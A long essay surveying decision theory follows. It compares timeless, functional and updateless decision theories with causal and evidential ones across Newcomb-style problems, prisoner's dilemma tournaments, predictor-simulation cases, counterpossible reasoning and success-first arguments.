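Each kind of agent would earn $499,000 more by taking one box than by taking both, whatever the other kind did. One commenter therefore says that the causal agent has made a mistake but loses less by it than the timeless agent does. The timeless agent still earns less, though, and copying the causal agent wouldn't help her, because they would then get $1,000 each.

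The causal agent is a free rider. The box is full half the time because timeless agents take only one box, and anyone who takes both benefits from this. Someone who takes eggs from an unattended farm stall without paying benefits in the same way, since the farmer leaves the eggs out because most customers pay.

### One causal agent among ninety-nine timeless ones

Arbital's *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* discusses Wei Dai's example of free riding without a predictor. (LDT stands for logical decision theory, Arbital's name for the family that includes TDT, UDT and FDT.) Ninety-nine timeless agents and one causal agent each play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against every other agent, without knowing which kind of agent they face. The payoffs run from 1 to 4, as in Altair's version, with 3 each for mutual cooperation.

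A timeless agent faces 98 players who will choose as she does and one causal agent who will defect. If she cooperates, she averages (98 × 3 + 1 × 1) / 99, or about 2.98. If she defects, so does everyone else, and she averages 2. She therefore cooperates, and the causal agent, who defects against 99 cooperators, averages 4.

The result doesn't depend on the causal agent being so rare. In a large population where a share *t* of the players are timeless and the rest are causal, the timeless players cooperate if *t* is above one half. They then average 3t + (1 − t) = 1 + 2t, while the causal players average 4t + 2(1 − t) = 2 + 2t.

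| Share of timeless players | Timeless average | Causal average |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.98 | 3.98 |
| 75% | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| 51% | 2.02 | 3.02 |
| 49% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Causal players earn one point more than timeless players until the timeless players stop cooperating, after which everyone gets 2. If players imitated whoever was earning more, causal players would spread until cooperation collapsed.

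A commenter on Arbital denies that the timeless agents are losing, since cooperating earns them more than defecting would, and they could bring the causal agent down to their level only by defecting. This is a good defence of their choice, but dominance depends on which procedure earns more, and here the causal agent earns more.

Arbital gives two replies of its own. One adds an agent called LDT-Prime, which, like TDT-prime, doesn't assume that its choice will match the others'. It defects and gets 4, and it also does well in Newcomb's problem, so the causal agent's success here doesn't show an advantage specific to CDT. But this works only if few agents do it. If all 99 timeless players adopted variants that let them ignore one another, they would all defect and get 2 each.

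The other reply is that the tournament is unfair. As stated, it isn't quite decision-determined, because the players don't all have the same opponents. Someone who always cooperated would average 3 in the causal agent's place, against 99 cooperators, while the timeless agents average 2.98 for the same choice. We can fix this by comparing how different agents do in the same position, against 98 timeless opponents. A timeless player then gets 3 a game and a causal player gets 4.

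Even after the repair, defecting is worth 4 to a causal player but only 2 to a timeless one, because if her computation returned "defect", her 98 opponents would defect as well. On this view the payoff depends on who is defecting, so the problem is not decision-determined. But a causal decision theorist can reject the figure of 2 because, as with the simulated agent, no timeless player ever defects here and gets it.

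Arbital illustrates the disagreement with a $20 bill lying in the street. Two days ago, a predictor bombed an orphanage if the logical decision algorithm would pick up the bill in this situation. An agent who runs that algorithm leaves the money alone. A causal agent picks it up and thinks the test was fair, because the bombing is in the past and anyone could have taken the same $20. The logical agent thinks it was unfair, because the bombing depended only on her choice and not on the causal agent's.

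If the timeless agent is right about this, TDT's supporters also lose the assumption that every action-determined problem is decision-determined. They relied on it to argue that moving from CDT to TDT lets an agent handle more problems without losing any. The $20 bill problem is action-determined by causal standards but not decision-determined by timeless ones. Arbital accepts that this technically refutes the claim that the class of fair problems on which logical agents prosper is strictly larger than the corresponding class for CDT. It also grants that the tournament seems fairly natural.

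### What this means for playing against a twin

Supporters often cite the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy as a success for TDT. That problem is decision-determined, but it pairs a timeless player with a cooperator and a causal player with a defector. The result changes if both players face the same opponent, who doesn't know which kind of agent she is playing.

| Opponent | Timeless player gets | Causal player gets |
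|---|---|---|
| Her own copy | 3 | 2 |
| A timeless agent who expects to meet her own kind | 3 | 4 |
| A causal agent, known to be one | 2 | 2 |

Against a fixed opponent who can't tell players apart, defecting always earns one point more than cooperating, so a timeless player can't do better than a causal one. The timeless player's advantage in the twin case comes entirely from the rule that pairs each player with her own copy.

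Timeless agents would do better in the tournament if they could tell who was who. They would cooperate with one another and defect against the causal agent, so they would average about 2.99 while she got 2. This version isn't decision-determined either, and showing that doesn't require any disputed counterfactuals. Timeless agents would also defect against a player who always cooperated, so she would get 1 per game against them, while they would get 3 against one another for making the same choice. If supporters exclude the anonymous tournament because only some of the players mirror each other, they can't count the version with recognition as a win for TDT.

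### An agent who can work out the prediction

A timeless agent can also do badly because she knows too much. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Gary Drescher proposed the problem called "agent simulates predictor" on a private mailing list in April 2010, and Vladimir Slepnev published it in May 2011. It is Newcomb's problem with an agent who has far more computing power than the predictor. He can't simulate her, but he can reason about her in general terms. The result is as follows:

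1. The agent simulates the predictor and finds out whether he filled the opaque box.
2. She now treats the contents as a known fact that her choice doesn't affect, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better.
3. The predictor can work out steps 1 and 2 without running the simulation. He expects her to take both boxes and leaves the opaque one empty.
4. She takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

A simpler agent who couldn't work out the prediction would take one box. The predictor would expect this, and she would get the million.

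The second step is open to question, because the agent could keep an arrow from her own computation to the prediction even after she has worked out what the prediction was, and then take one box. A timeless hitchhiker had the same choice about whether to treat her rescue as settled, but she learned of the rescue by observing it. This agent learns of the prediction by calculation, and under TDT she has to make calculations about other agents to draw her diagram.

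*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes two exact versions of the problem. Both use Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The agent is a UDT program that looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then to $1,000,000, then to $1,000, then to nothing. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

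In the version where the agent fails, the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to a certain length, and the agent searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic. Because the predictor's search is finite, Peano arithmetic can prove whether the box is full. If it is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and takes both. If it is empty, the agent proves that taking both leads to $1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and again takes both. ZFC therefore has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

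The agent succeeds if the two exchange methods, so that the predictor uses Peano arithmetic with no limit on proof length and the agent uses ZFC with a limit. The agent can then prove that it will take one box if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it will. It can therefore prove that the contents of the box depend on its action and that taking one box leads to $1,000,000. It takes one box, and the predictor has filled it because he can trace the agent's finite search. So an agent can reason about its predictor and still do well, provided that it trusts his proofs and can't run his search to the end. In the version where the agent fails, its axioms can't prove that the predictor's are consistent. One commenter suggests that an agent with so little reason to trust the predictor might be right to take both boxes.

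A causal agent also takes both boxes in this problem and gets $1,000, as does an evidential agent who has worked out the prediction. The problem therefore doesn't show TDT earning less than either rival, but a timeless agent does worse in it than a less powerful agent of her own kind. If the problem were decision-determined, that would refute the claim that she always matches Gloria.

*Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* is a LessWrong discussion of whether it belongs in that class. The person who raised the question thinks the agent's algorithm matters, because the predictor can foresee only choices that come from sufficiently simple algorithms. If so, two agents could both take one box and earn different amounts because one was harder to predict. A contributor who had defined three classes of fair problems for UDT agrees that this problem fits none of them. Another replies that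 if the problem came up many times, the predictor could learn the agent's policy from earlier rounds, whatever her code, so her payoff would eventually depend only on what she chose. A third sees no reason to exclude a problem that a better decision theory might solve.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) offers one possible solution. The agent stops early in its calculations, before it has worked out the prediction, and chooses a policy for using whatever it learns later. The predictor has enough computing power to follow this early stage, so the agent does best by choosing a policy of taking one box. But abramdemski calls the method "just a dirty trick", because it offers no principle for deciding when to stop. The agent has to calculate for long enough to form beliefs that support a sensible policy, but stop before it knows the prediction.

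### Bargaining with someone who can foresee the answer

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which greater predictive power also hurts the agent that has it. A human and a UDT agent who can simulate her each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets their own number in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that her opponent is an excellent predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee this and write 1, since any higher number would leave it with nothing. She is right, so she gets $9 and the agent gets $1.

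The agent can profit even if the predictor sometimes errs. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the game to writing numbers from 0 to 3. Suppose the predictor writes 1 if he expects her to write 2, and 2 if he expects her to write 1. If he is right with probability *p*, writing 2 earns her an average of 2*p* dollars, while writing 1 earns her $1 for certain. She should therefore write 2 whenever he is right more than half the time.

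One commenter explains the result as a form of commitment. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people can gain by visibly giving up some of their options, and a player whose opponent can foresee her move has in effect done this. Similarly, in Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, any driver who wants to live will lose to a car with a rock on the accelerator.

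A timeless agent might do better if the human's demand depended on how she expected the agent to respond. Suppose the agent always wrote 5, and that with probability *x* the human would realise this and write 5 herself. The agent would then get $5 with probability *x* and otherwise nothing, which is better than a certain $1 if *x* is above 20%. But the human in the example knows little about how the agent works. If she would have written 9 in any case, the agent can't influence her and can get at most $1. A causal agent who could foresee her move would also write 1, so CDT has no advantage in this game.

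### How much of the dominance claim survives

The table sorts the cases by whether players who make the same choice earn the same amount.

| Problem | Timeless agent | Causal agent | Same choice, same payoff? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor penalises anyone running TDT | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | No |
| Predictor simulates a timeless agent | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | Yes, for choices players actually make |
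| Ten boxes | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | Yes, for choices players actually make |
| Prisoner's dilemmas with 98 anonymous timeless opponents | 3 per game | 4 per game | Yes, for choices players actually make |
| Agent simulates predictor | $1,000 | $1,000 | No, if some one-boxers are harder to predict |
| Bargaining with a human who writes 9 | $1 | $1 | No, if she demands less from poor predictors |

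If the class of fair problems is defined by what players actually choose and earn, three of these problems belong to it, and TDT doesn't dominate CDT. A supporter of TDT can exclude all three by also counting what a timeless agent would earn if her computation returned something else. Then none of the cases in the table refutes dominance, but the class is no longer neutral between the theories, because a causal decision theorist who rejects those counterfactuals has no reason to accept that the excluded problems are unfair.

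One could try to exclude problems designed to favour one theory, without using counterfactuals, by banning any problem whose description refers to a particular decision procedure. The ban would allow Newcomb's problem, since the predictor studies whoever is playing, and a prisoner's dilemma against one's own copy. But players often know something about other people's decision procedures. The ban would therefore exclude any game against an opponent known to use TDT or CDT, even if nobody had designed the game to favour one theory. It would also exclude more everyday situations as TDT became more popular, because a timeless agent would more often deal with people who reasoned as she did.

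Even a neutral class would leave out many real predictors, who predict some kinds of agent better than others. *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* suggests that some predictors might even want to eliminate agents they can't predict. An agent who is easy to predict could then do better than a timeless agent who isn't, though both would make the same choices.

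## Deciding which computations count as the same

To exclude the problems where TDT agents earn less, the theory's supporters have to say what a timeless agent would have earned if her computation had returned a different output. The claim that she chooses as Gloria does relies on the same kind of counterfactual. Both depend on the agent having the right diagram, but Altair admits that deciding where to put logical nodes, and what probabilities to give them, is "not yet an algorithmic process".

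In the standard examples, the writer supplies the diagram. The two calculators share a node because both are described as multiplying the same numbers. An agent in the world would have to find such links herself and assign probabilities to mathematical statements she hasn't proved or disproved. The probability that an unknown digit is odd is obviously one half, but there is no agreed rule for conjectures in general. Altair adds that if the universe is deterministic, all uncertainty could count as uncertainty about what the laws of physics imply. A coin toss would then also be the result of a computation, and it is unclear which events should get logical nodes and which should be treated as ordinary chance.

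### An attempt with graphs

In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), Soares and Fallenstein tried to formalise UDT without relying on a human to draw the diagram. The difficulties they met concern the step UDT shares with TDT. Their first attempt, like TDT, uses a graph with a logical node for the agent's algorithm.

The first obstacle is building the graph. An accurate description of the world is in terms of transistors or molecules, not algorithms. The agent would have to recognise her algorithm on another machine even if someone had written it in a different programming language or deliberately scrambled the code.

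Finding exact copies wouldn't be enough either. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. With the payoffs of 0 to 3 from their dilemma between copies, she should reckon:

Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6

Defect: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

If she looks only for perfect copies, she will find none, so she will leave out the arrow to her opponent and defect. She will also defect if she draws the arrow but puts the chance of a match at 70%, because cooperating is better only when that chance is above 75%.

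The second obstacle is working out what else changes when the agent's node changes. This is easy when an opponent is programmed to copy the agent 80% of the time, because his program refers to hers. Other people's algorithms may only resemble hers, or may contain a rough model of her that is wrong in places. Nobody has a rule for how much a change in her computation should carry over to those algorithms.

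### Supposing something impossible

The second obstacle is hard to remove because supposing an output that the computation doesn't return means supposing a mathematical falsehood. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible supposition a counterpossible. Some seem easy to judge. Soares and Fallenstein's example is P = NP, the unproved and widely doubted claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. It seems right to say that much of the internet's cryptography would fail if P = NP were true, and it would still seem right after someone had proved P = NP false. But in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so no counterpossible is better supported than any other.

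Wolfgang Schwarz raises this objection to FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). If an agent accepted everything that followed from a false assumption about her output, as mathematicians do in a proof by contradiction, she could conclude that two-boxing would leave the opaque box empty, that it would leave a million in it, and that it would leave a round square in it.

Schwarz also worries that an agent who supposes a false output will have degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. She presumably remains certain of elementary arithmetic, which implies the true output, and those laws require anyone certain of some premises to be certain of what they imply. In that case the P in the timeless formula isn't strictly a probability.

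The other worry is which of an agent's choices to keep fixed when she considers changing one of them. Suppose a timeless agent takes one box when the clear box holds $1,000 and also when it holds $999. When she considers taking both in the first case, should she assume she still takes one in the second? If the two choices change together, she may choose an act in one problem because of the consequences of a different act in another.

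Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares didn't use an ordinary supposition instead, such as "I am the kind of agent who takes one box". That supposition involves no impossibility, and a predictor who examined a different kind of agent would have made a different prediction. But this approach probably wouldn't favor cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma between twins. If one twin supposes only that *she* is a different kind of agent, the other stays as he is, and defecting looks better again.

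### An attempt with proof search

Soares and Fallenstein's second attempt does not use the graph. The agent has a description of the whole environment as a program, which contains her and returns a payoff. Like the UDT program in the agent-simulates-predictor problem, she goes through the payoffs from best to worst and takes the first action that she can prove, in Peano arithmetic, leads to the payoff she is considering.

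When she plays against an exact twin, she first looks for a proof that one of her actions brings a payoff of 3. She finds none for cooperating, and none for defecting, because her twin would defect as well. She then tries 2, proves that cooperating brings it, and cooperates. She never had to locate her twin, because the proof itself shows that his choice matches hers. This would be true even if his code were scrambled, as long as a proof existed.

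This is a real advance over the graph. No computer could carry out the unlimited search, but that doesn't matter much for a definition of the best action. However, the definition handles chance poorly because it requires a proof that an action leads to a definite result. It also fails if Peano arithmetic can't prove the relevant facts, which may happen when the predictor is searching for proofs about the agent.

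The method fails more surprisingly when someone uses it to advise a different program. Suppose the options High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1, and the program always returns Low. Peano arithmetic can prove that the program doesn't return Med, so it can also prove the statement "if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3", because the first half is false. If the search tries Med before High, it recommends Med, which actually pays 2.

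The agent avoids this trap when she applies the method to herself. Suppose there were a proof that she doesn't take some action. There would then also be a proof that this action leads to the best payoff on the list, so her search would end in its first round. Since she couldn't take that action, she would have to take another one that provably leads to the best payoff, and she would actually get that payoff. If no other action provably leads to the best payoff, then no proof rules out any of her actions, and every proof she finds describes a genuine consequence.

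So the method works for the agent's own choices when no chance is involved and the proofs are available. Soares and Fallenstein still find its treatment of other programs troubling. They wonder how complicated something must be before it makes sense to ask what would happen if it chose differently, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it would qualify.

### Two calculators and a minus sign

Even with a satisfactory theory of impossible suppositions, the agent would still have to decide which physical systems run her computation. William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, denies that this question has an objective answer. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary calculator wouldn't. If the sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign. If people in that country use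 the sign for positive numbers, it does the same computation as ours. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes here, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how someone chooses to read the displays.

The minus sign by itself is not a serious problem for TDT. The inspector who sees 669186 in Mongolia can infer that a foreign calculator on Neptune shows −669186, whatever the sign means there. Her diagram needs an arrow from the product to each screen, and the arrow to the Neptune screen can reverse the sign. Likewise, a predictor's simulation could write "two" whenever the agent would take one box. As long as the predictor knew this when he filled the boxes, the payoffs would be the same.

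MacAskill's wider point is harder to answer. On most accounts, a physical system runs a computation if one can match its states with the computation's steps, and with enough ingenuity one can do this for almost any system and almost any computation. Part of the American economy might match the agent's deliberation. If she supposed a different output, she would then have to suppose a different economy, and that difference could outweigh the money in the boxes. Ruling out such matches requires an account of which matches count. Levinstein and Soares (2020), who defend FDT, accept in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full statement of it needs a theory of "algorithmic similarity" as well as one of logical counterfactuals.

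### A predictor who goes by nationality

Many predictors don't run anything like the agent's computation. MacAskill suggests that Scots might tend to take one box and the English two, in which case a predictor could do better than chance by asking where people come from. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works out how such a predictor could operate. One of his examples has two groups, which can stand here for the two nationalities:

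- The English make up 80% of players, and 5% of them take one box.
- Scots make up 20% of players, and 55% of them take one box.

The predictor expects every Scot and a random 13.9% of the English to take one box. His predictions are then correct for 77% of the people who take one box and 77% of those who take both.

Another predictor runs the player's computation and predicts its result 77% of the time and the opposite otherwise. He is as accurate as the predictor who goes by a trait, and with either one, one-boxers leave with $770,000 on average and two-boxers with $231,000. Suppose the player knows which kind of predictor she faces but, if he goes by a trait, not which one.

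| | Predictor runs her computation | Predictor goes by nationality |
|---|---|---|
| EDT: one box | $770,000 | $770,000 |
| EDT: two boxes | $231,000 | $231,000 |
| TDT: one box | $770,000 | $311,200 |
| TDT: two boxes | $231,000 | $312,200 |
| Timeless agent takes | one | both |

In the second case, no arrow runs from her computation to the prediction. The predictor fills the box for 0.8 × 13.9% + 20% = 31.12% of players, and the timeless agent uses this figure as her probability that the box is full, whether she takes one box or both. If she learned more about herself, the figure might change, but taking both boxes would still earn her $1,000 more. An evidential agent who considers herself a typical player takes one box in both cases.

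MacAskill objects that this undercuts the reason for wanting a theory like TDT. People who favour one-boxing usually point out that one-boxers end up rich, without first asking how the predictor works. In this case, a timeless agent takes both boxes even though one-boxers end up more than three times as rich as two-boxers.

But her choice earns more. If timeless agents are spread across the two nations like everyone else, and are too few to affect the predictor's figures, they can expect $312,200 each. Agents who always take one box, spread in the same way, can expect $311,200. The one-boxers in the record did well because many of them were Scots, and adopting a different decision theory doesn't change an agent's nationality.

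Sjölander quantifies the difference for CDT and EDT. Suppose a policy-maker could make everyone follow either theory. Let Δ be the probability that the predictor expects two boxes under CDT minus the probability that he expects them under EDT. CDT earns more when Δ is below 0.001, the ratio of the thousand to the million, and EDT earns more when Δ is above that. Δ is 0.77 − 0.23 = 0.54 for the predictor who runs the computation, and 0 for the one who goes by nationality, unless he surveys the two nations again. Although the predictors are equally accurate, a timeless agent who knows which one she faces matches the better theory in each case.

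Predictors of the second kind are plausible. In an experiment that Neal describes, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions. No such program existed. Of the 40 people, 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. They chose the rule using the same 40 people, so those figures are probably too high, but EDT and CDT lead to different choices even with much less accurate predictors.

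### Replies from supporters

Abram Demski replies to MacAskill in *FDT fails to get the answer Y&S want in most instances*. He accepts that FDT seems to take both boxes more often than its supporters would like, but doubts that taking one box is right against a predictor this crude. He suggests separating problems in which the act is only evidence about the prediction from those in which the prediction depends on the agent's decision function. He sees no reason why Yudkowsky and Soares should want an agent to take one box in the first kind.

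He also thinks nationality may be more than a correlate of the choice. Suppose a tenth of Scots take both boxes because of a fairy tale they grew up with. A player in that tenth might conclude that if she took one box, the rest of them would too. If 5% of Scots had been taking one box, the share would rise to 15%, and a predictor who went by the majority would still expect her to take two. If 45% had been, it would rise to 55%, and the predictor would expect her to take one. So whether she should take one box or two may depend on how her compatriots were raised and how evenly they were divided, which she is unlikely to know.

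MacAskill argues that cases like this make the theory implausibly discontinuous. A series of predictors could run from a gene that happens to affect both the choice and the money, through a clerk who barely understands his instructions, to someone who follows the agent's whole reasoning. Somewhere in the series, a tiny physical change must switch the theory's recommendation from taking two boxes to taking one.

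The jump is less strange if the agent is unsure how the predictor works. Let *c* be her probability that his prediction depends on her computation, with 77% accuracy. Taking one box gains her an expected $539,000 with probability *c* and loses her $1,000 otherwise, so she should take it when *c* is above about 0.19%. As *c* rises, the values of the two options change smoothly, and her choice switches where they cross, as it does in any theory that compares expected utilities. This doesn't help if MacAskill is right that there is no fact about whether the clerk runs her computation, because *c* would not be the probability of any definite claim.

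Neal's paper instead challenges TDT's advantage over CDT. He argues that only a predictor who simulated people's thoughts could be nearly perfect, and that on a widely held view of the mind the simulated person would be conscious. A player would then be unable to tell whether she was the real player or the simulated one. If she is the simulation, taking one box *causes* the predictor to fill the box, which gives a causal agent a reason to do it. If she cares about what the real player receives, even a 0.1% chance of being the simulation is enough to make taking one box worthwhile. Causal and timeless agents therefore both take one box against simulators, and both take two against crude predictors. If those were the only kinds of predictor, the two theories would earn the same in Newcomb's problem.

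The causal agent loses her reason to take one box if she can be sure that she isn't the simulation. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), a LessWrong post, says that one can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, though at least one reader disagreed. With that stipulation, a causal agent goes back to taking both boxes. A timeless agent still takes one, because her reasoning depends on the predictor reaching the result of her computation, whether or not she could be the simulation. TDT therefore keeps its advantage over CDT when the predictor follows an agent's reasoning without creating a second person she might be.

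### Conditioning on the output

When Yudkowsky set out TDT in 2009, Dai noticed that it was a causal theory with a logical node, whereas his own was closer to an evidential one. Dai's agent takes it as a provisional axiom that her algorithm returns a certain output. She then revises her probabilities for everything else, including other mathematical facts, and works out the expected utility. In the notation used for TDT, this replaces the intervention with ordinary conditioning:

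EU(a) = Σ U(o) × P(o | L = a)

The change simplifies the theory because the agent no longer needs to know which way the arrows point. If her output is evidence about a twin's or predictor's output, conditioning automatically accounts for that.

Dai's version also allows inferences that an intervention would block. In the chewing-gum problem, the gene may influence which algorithm a person runs. An agent who doesn't know her own algorithm might take its output as evidence about her genes and give up gum, as an evidential agent would. If she knows her algorithm and how common the gene is among people who run it, the output gives her no further evidence about her genes, so she chews. To handle such cases, Dai's version requires the agent to know more about herself, while Yudkowsky's requires a better causal diagram. Dai's version also inherits EDT's difficulty with actions that the agent is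 certain she won't take.

### Mechanised causal graphs

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, found a way to write all these theories in one notation. A mechanised graph has an extra node above each ordinary variable for the mechanism that sets its probabilities. The mechanism above the decision D is the agent's decision rule, written D̃, which says how she responds to whatever she observes. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from D̃ to D and another from D̃ to the predictor's mechanism, which determines the prediction. With Obs for what the agent has observed, the three main theories are:

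EDT: E(U | D = d, Obs)

CDT: E(U | do(D = d), Obs)

FDT: E(U | do(D̃ = d̃))

MacDermott and colleagues sort decision theories by two questions. The first is whether the agent conditions, intervenes on a physical variable, or intervenes on a logical variable, which changes everything that runs the same code. The second is whether she updates on her observations before choosing ("updateful") or doesn't ("updateless"). Combining the answers gives six theories.

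| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

TDT belongs in the third row if the agent holds fixed what she sees in the transparent boxes. The fifth row is the most informative about sameness of computation. An updateless causal agent takes one box even though her model has no logical nodes, because her decision rule physically influenced what the predictor found when he examined her. She does worse than FDT only against the twin, whose decision rule has a common origin with hers but isn't an effect of it. TDT's supporters can therefore get much of what they want from Newcomb's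 problem without impossible suppositions if they adopt an updateless theory. Without such suppositions, the agent cooperates with a twin only if she conditions instead of intervening.

The notation also helps with another of Demski's replies. Following Yudkowsky, he says that CDT takes its diagram as given, just as FDT does. He suggests that a robot playing against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to learn that it controls both players than that the two are causally separate. But MacDermott and colleagues describe how a causal agent could in principle learn her diagram. She would find many similar agents in the same situation, assign them actions at random in a way no predictor could foresee, and record the results. An evidential agent would only need to observe what such agents do and earn. For FDT, nobody can describe an experiment that makes an algorithm return, everywhere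 it runs, something other than what it does return. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's "epistemic problem", and suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute.

### A theorem, a conditional claim or a research aim

Recent formal work has clarified what is missing but hasn't supplied it. Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT if agents' beliefs are correct and their decision theory affects the payoff only through the act. Newcomb's problem breaks the second condition when the predictor can detect the decision theory itself, and the comparison then depends on Δ. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines an "embedded equilibrium" for games between agents whose policies may be related. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best reply to the others under an agreed account of what they would do if she changed hers. Classical game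 theory assumes that the others would keep their policies. If the agreed account links the players' policies instead, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. But the players start with this account, much as a timeless agent starts with her diagram.

The claim of dominance is therefore conditional. On decision-determined problems, a timeless agent never earns less than a causal or evidential agent if her diagram gives the right payoff for each output, but nobody has yet proved that the diagram does this.

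A useful dominance theorem would start from a description of the world that doesn't mention algorithms. It would give a rule for finding the agent's computation in that description and working out what depends on it, then show that an agent following the rule never does worse than one following CDT or EDT. Demski rightly treats finding such a rule as a research aim, and takes MacAskill's cases as requirements that a future account of logical counterfactuals should meet. That is a reasonable way to develop a theory, but supporters of timeless decision theory can't yet assume that it meets those requirements when they compare it with CDT.

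## Whether higher earnings show that a procedure is more rational

Suppose someone found the missing rule for drawing diagrams and proved that a timeless agent never earns less than a causal one on decision-determined problems. A causal decision theorist could accept the proof and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. She would say that choosing rationally is different from earning more, and that rational agents earn less in this problem. One-boxers' standard taunt, "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?", is aimed at this position.

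### Rachel and Irene

In 1978, Gibbard and Harper rejected the argument that people who earn more must be choosing more rationally. They thought that if a good predictor pays people he expects to choose irrationally, irrational people will get rich, and we learn nothing from this about how to choose.

James Joyce developed the reply in his 1999 book on causal decision theory, using a version of the problem without boxes. On Monday a psychologist offers you a thousand-dollar bill. He tells you that he predicted your answer on Friday and paid $1,000,000 into your account if he expected you to refuse. Rachel takes the bill and finds nothing in her account. Irene refuses it, finds the million in hers, and asks Rachel why she isn't rich.

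Rachel answers that the psychologist doesn't expect someone like her to refuse the thousand, so by Monday it was the most she could get, and she took it. Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were more like her. Joyce thinks Rachel can admit this without embarrassment, because she envies Irene's options rather than her choice.

| | Refuse the bill | Take the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Rachel's options on Monday | $0 | $1,000 |
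| Irene's options on Monday | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |

Anyone would prefer the second row, where the psychologist has deposited $1,000,000. But taking the bill pays $1,000 more in either row, so Rachel thinks Irene was lucky to get the deposit on Friday and foolish to refuse the bill on Monday.

Yudkowsky thinks this misdescribes Rachel's envy. If the psychologist had paid people for their genes, Rachel could reasonably envy Irene's genes. But the psychologist responded only to what Irene was going to choose, so all that separates Rachel from the million is a choice she is free to make. For Yudkowsky, part of what it means to be rational is never having to envy another person's mere choices.

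Rachel can answer that the psychologist made his prediction on Friday, so copying Irene's choice on Monday wouldn't have changed what he predicted about her. Rachel and Irene are then back to disagreeing about what would have happened if Rachel had chosen differently.

Greene (2018) points out in *Success-First Decision Theories* that the psychologist rewards people he predicts will refuse, whether or not refusing is rational. Greene reads Gibbard and Harper as saying only that the rewarded choice happens to be irrational. In his view, people who judge choices by their causal effects should accept that rational agents end up worse off in this case and stop blaming the psychologist.

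### Success-first decision theory

Greene would judge decision theories by how well their followers do, and he calls theories chosen on this basis success-first. He compares the decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a drug, who varies the treatment, controls for everything else, and sees who recovers. The decision theorist runs her experiment in her head, but she also has to say what she is varying.

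In Newcomb's problem, which choice earns more depends on whether the experiment varies acts or decision theories. If it varies acts, it holds the Friday deposit fixed, because the act doesn't affect it, and everyone who takes the thousand ends up $1,000 richer than she would otherwise have been. If it varies decision theories, starting before the psychologist makes his prediction, people whose theory tells them to refuse the thousand mostly end up with a million, and the others mostly end up with a thousand. Greene concludes that one-boxers and two-boxers needn't disagree about expected utility. They can both care only about causal effects, and disagree about whether to look at the effects of acts or of decision theories.

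A fair trial also needs controls. Greene assumes that the agents' beliefs match the real chances, since a flu treatment isn't at fault if it fails people who wrongly think they have flu. He also assumes that the agents have unlimited time to calculate. Like Yudkowsky, he excludes problems whose rewards refer to the agent's decision theory, since a drug isn't worse than a placebo just because someone poisons the patients who take it.

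The argument from higher earnings supports EDT less than one might expect. EDT's followers get rich in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, but Greene argues that their success doesn't generalise. They tend to end up poor when the boxes are transparent, so followers of other theories can use the same argument against them. In the smoking-lesion problem, people who avoid smoking because of their decision theory miss the pleasure of smoking without preventing any cancers.

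Greene then tests earlier theories of this kind. David Gauthier proposed that one should carry out whatever plan it was best to adopt at some earlier time. He didn't say which time, and in Newcomb's problem the best plan changes once the prediction has been made. Edward McClennen tied the plan to a resolution that the agent actually made, so his theory doesn't help an agent who first hears of the predictor when she is offered the boxes. Christopher Meacham's agents do what they would have bound themselves to do given their initial beliefs, before they had any evidence.

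Meacham's proposal looks much like UDT, but Greene finds a difficulty if "bound themselves" has its ordinary causal meaning. Suppose the predictor made its prediction at noon on 1 July 2017. Binding oneself to take one box helps only if one does it before then, so an agent with no evidence must estimate how likely it is that she is living before that moment. Against a near-perfect predictor, she should bind herself to one box if this probability is above 0.001 and to two if it is below, but it is hard to see how she could arrive at such a probability. Greene suggests that FDT might avoid the problem, since it concerns the output of a function rather than what an agent can cause at a given time.

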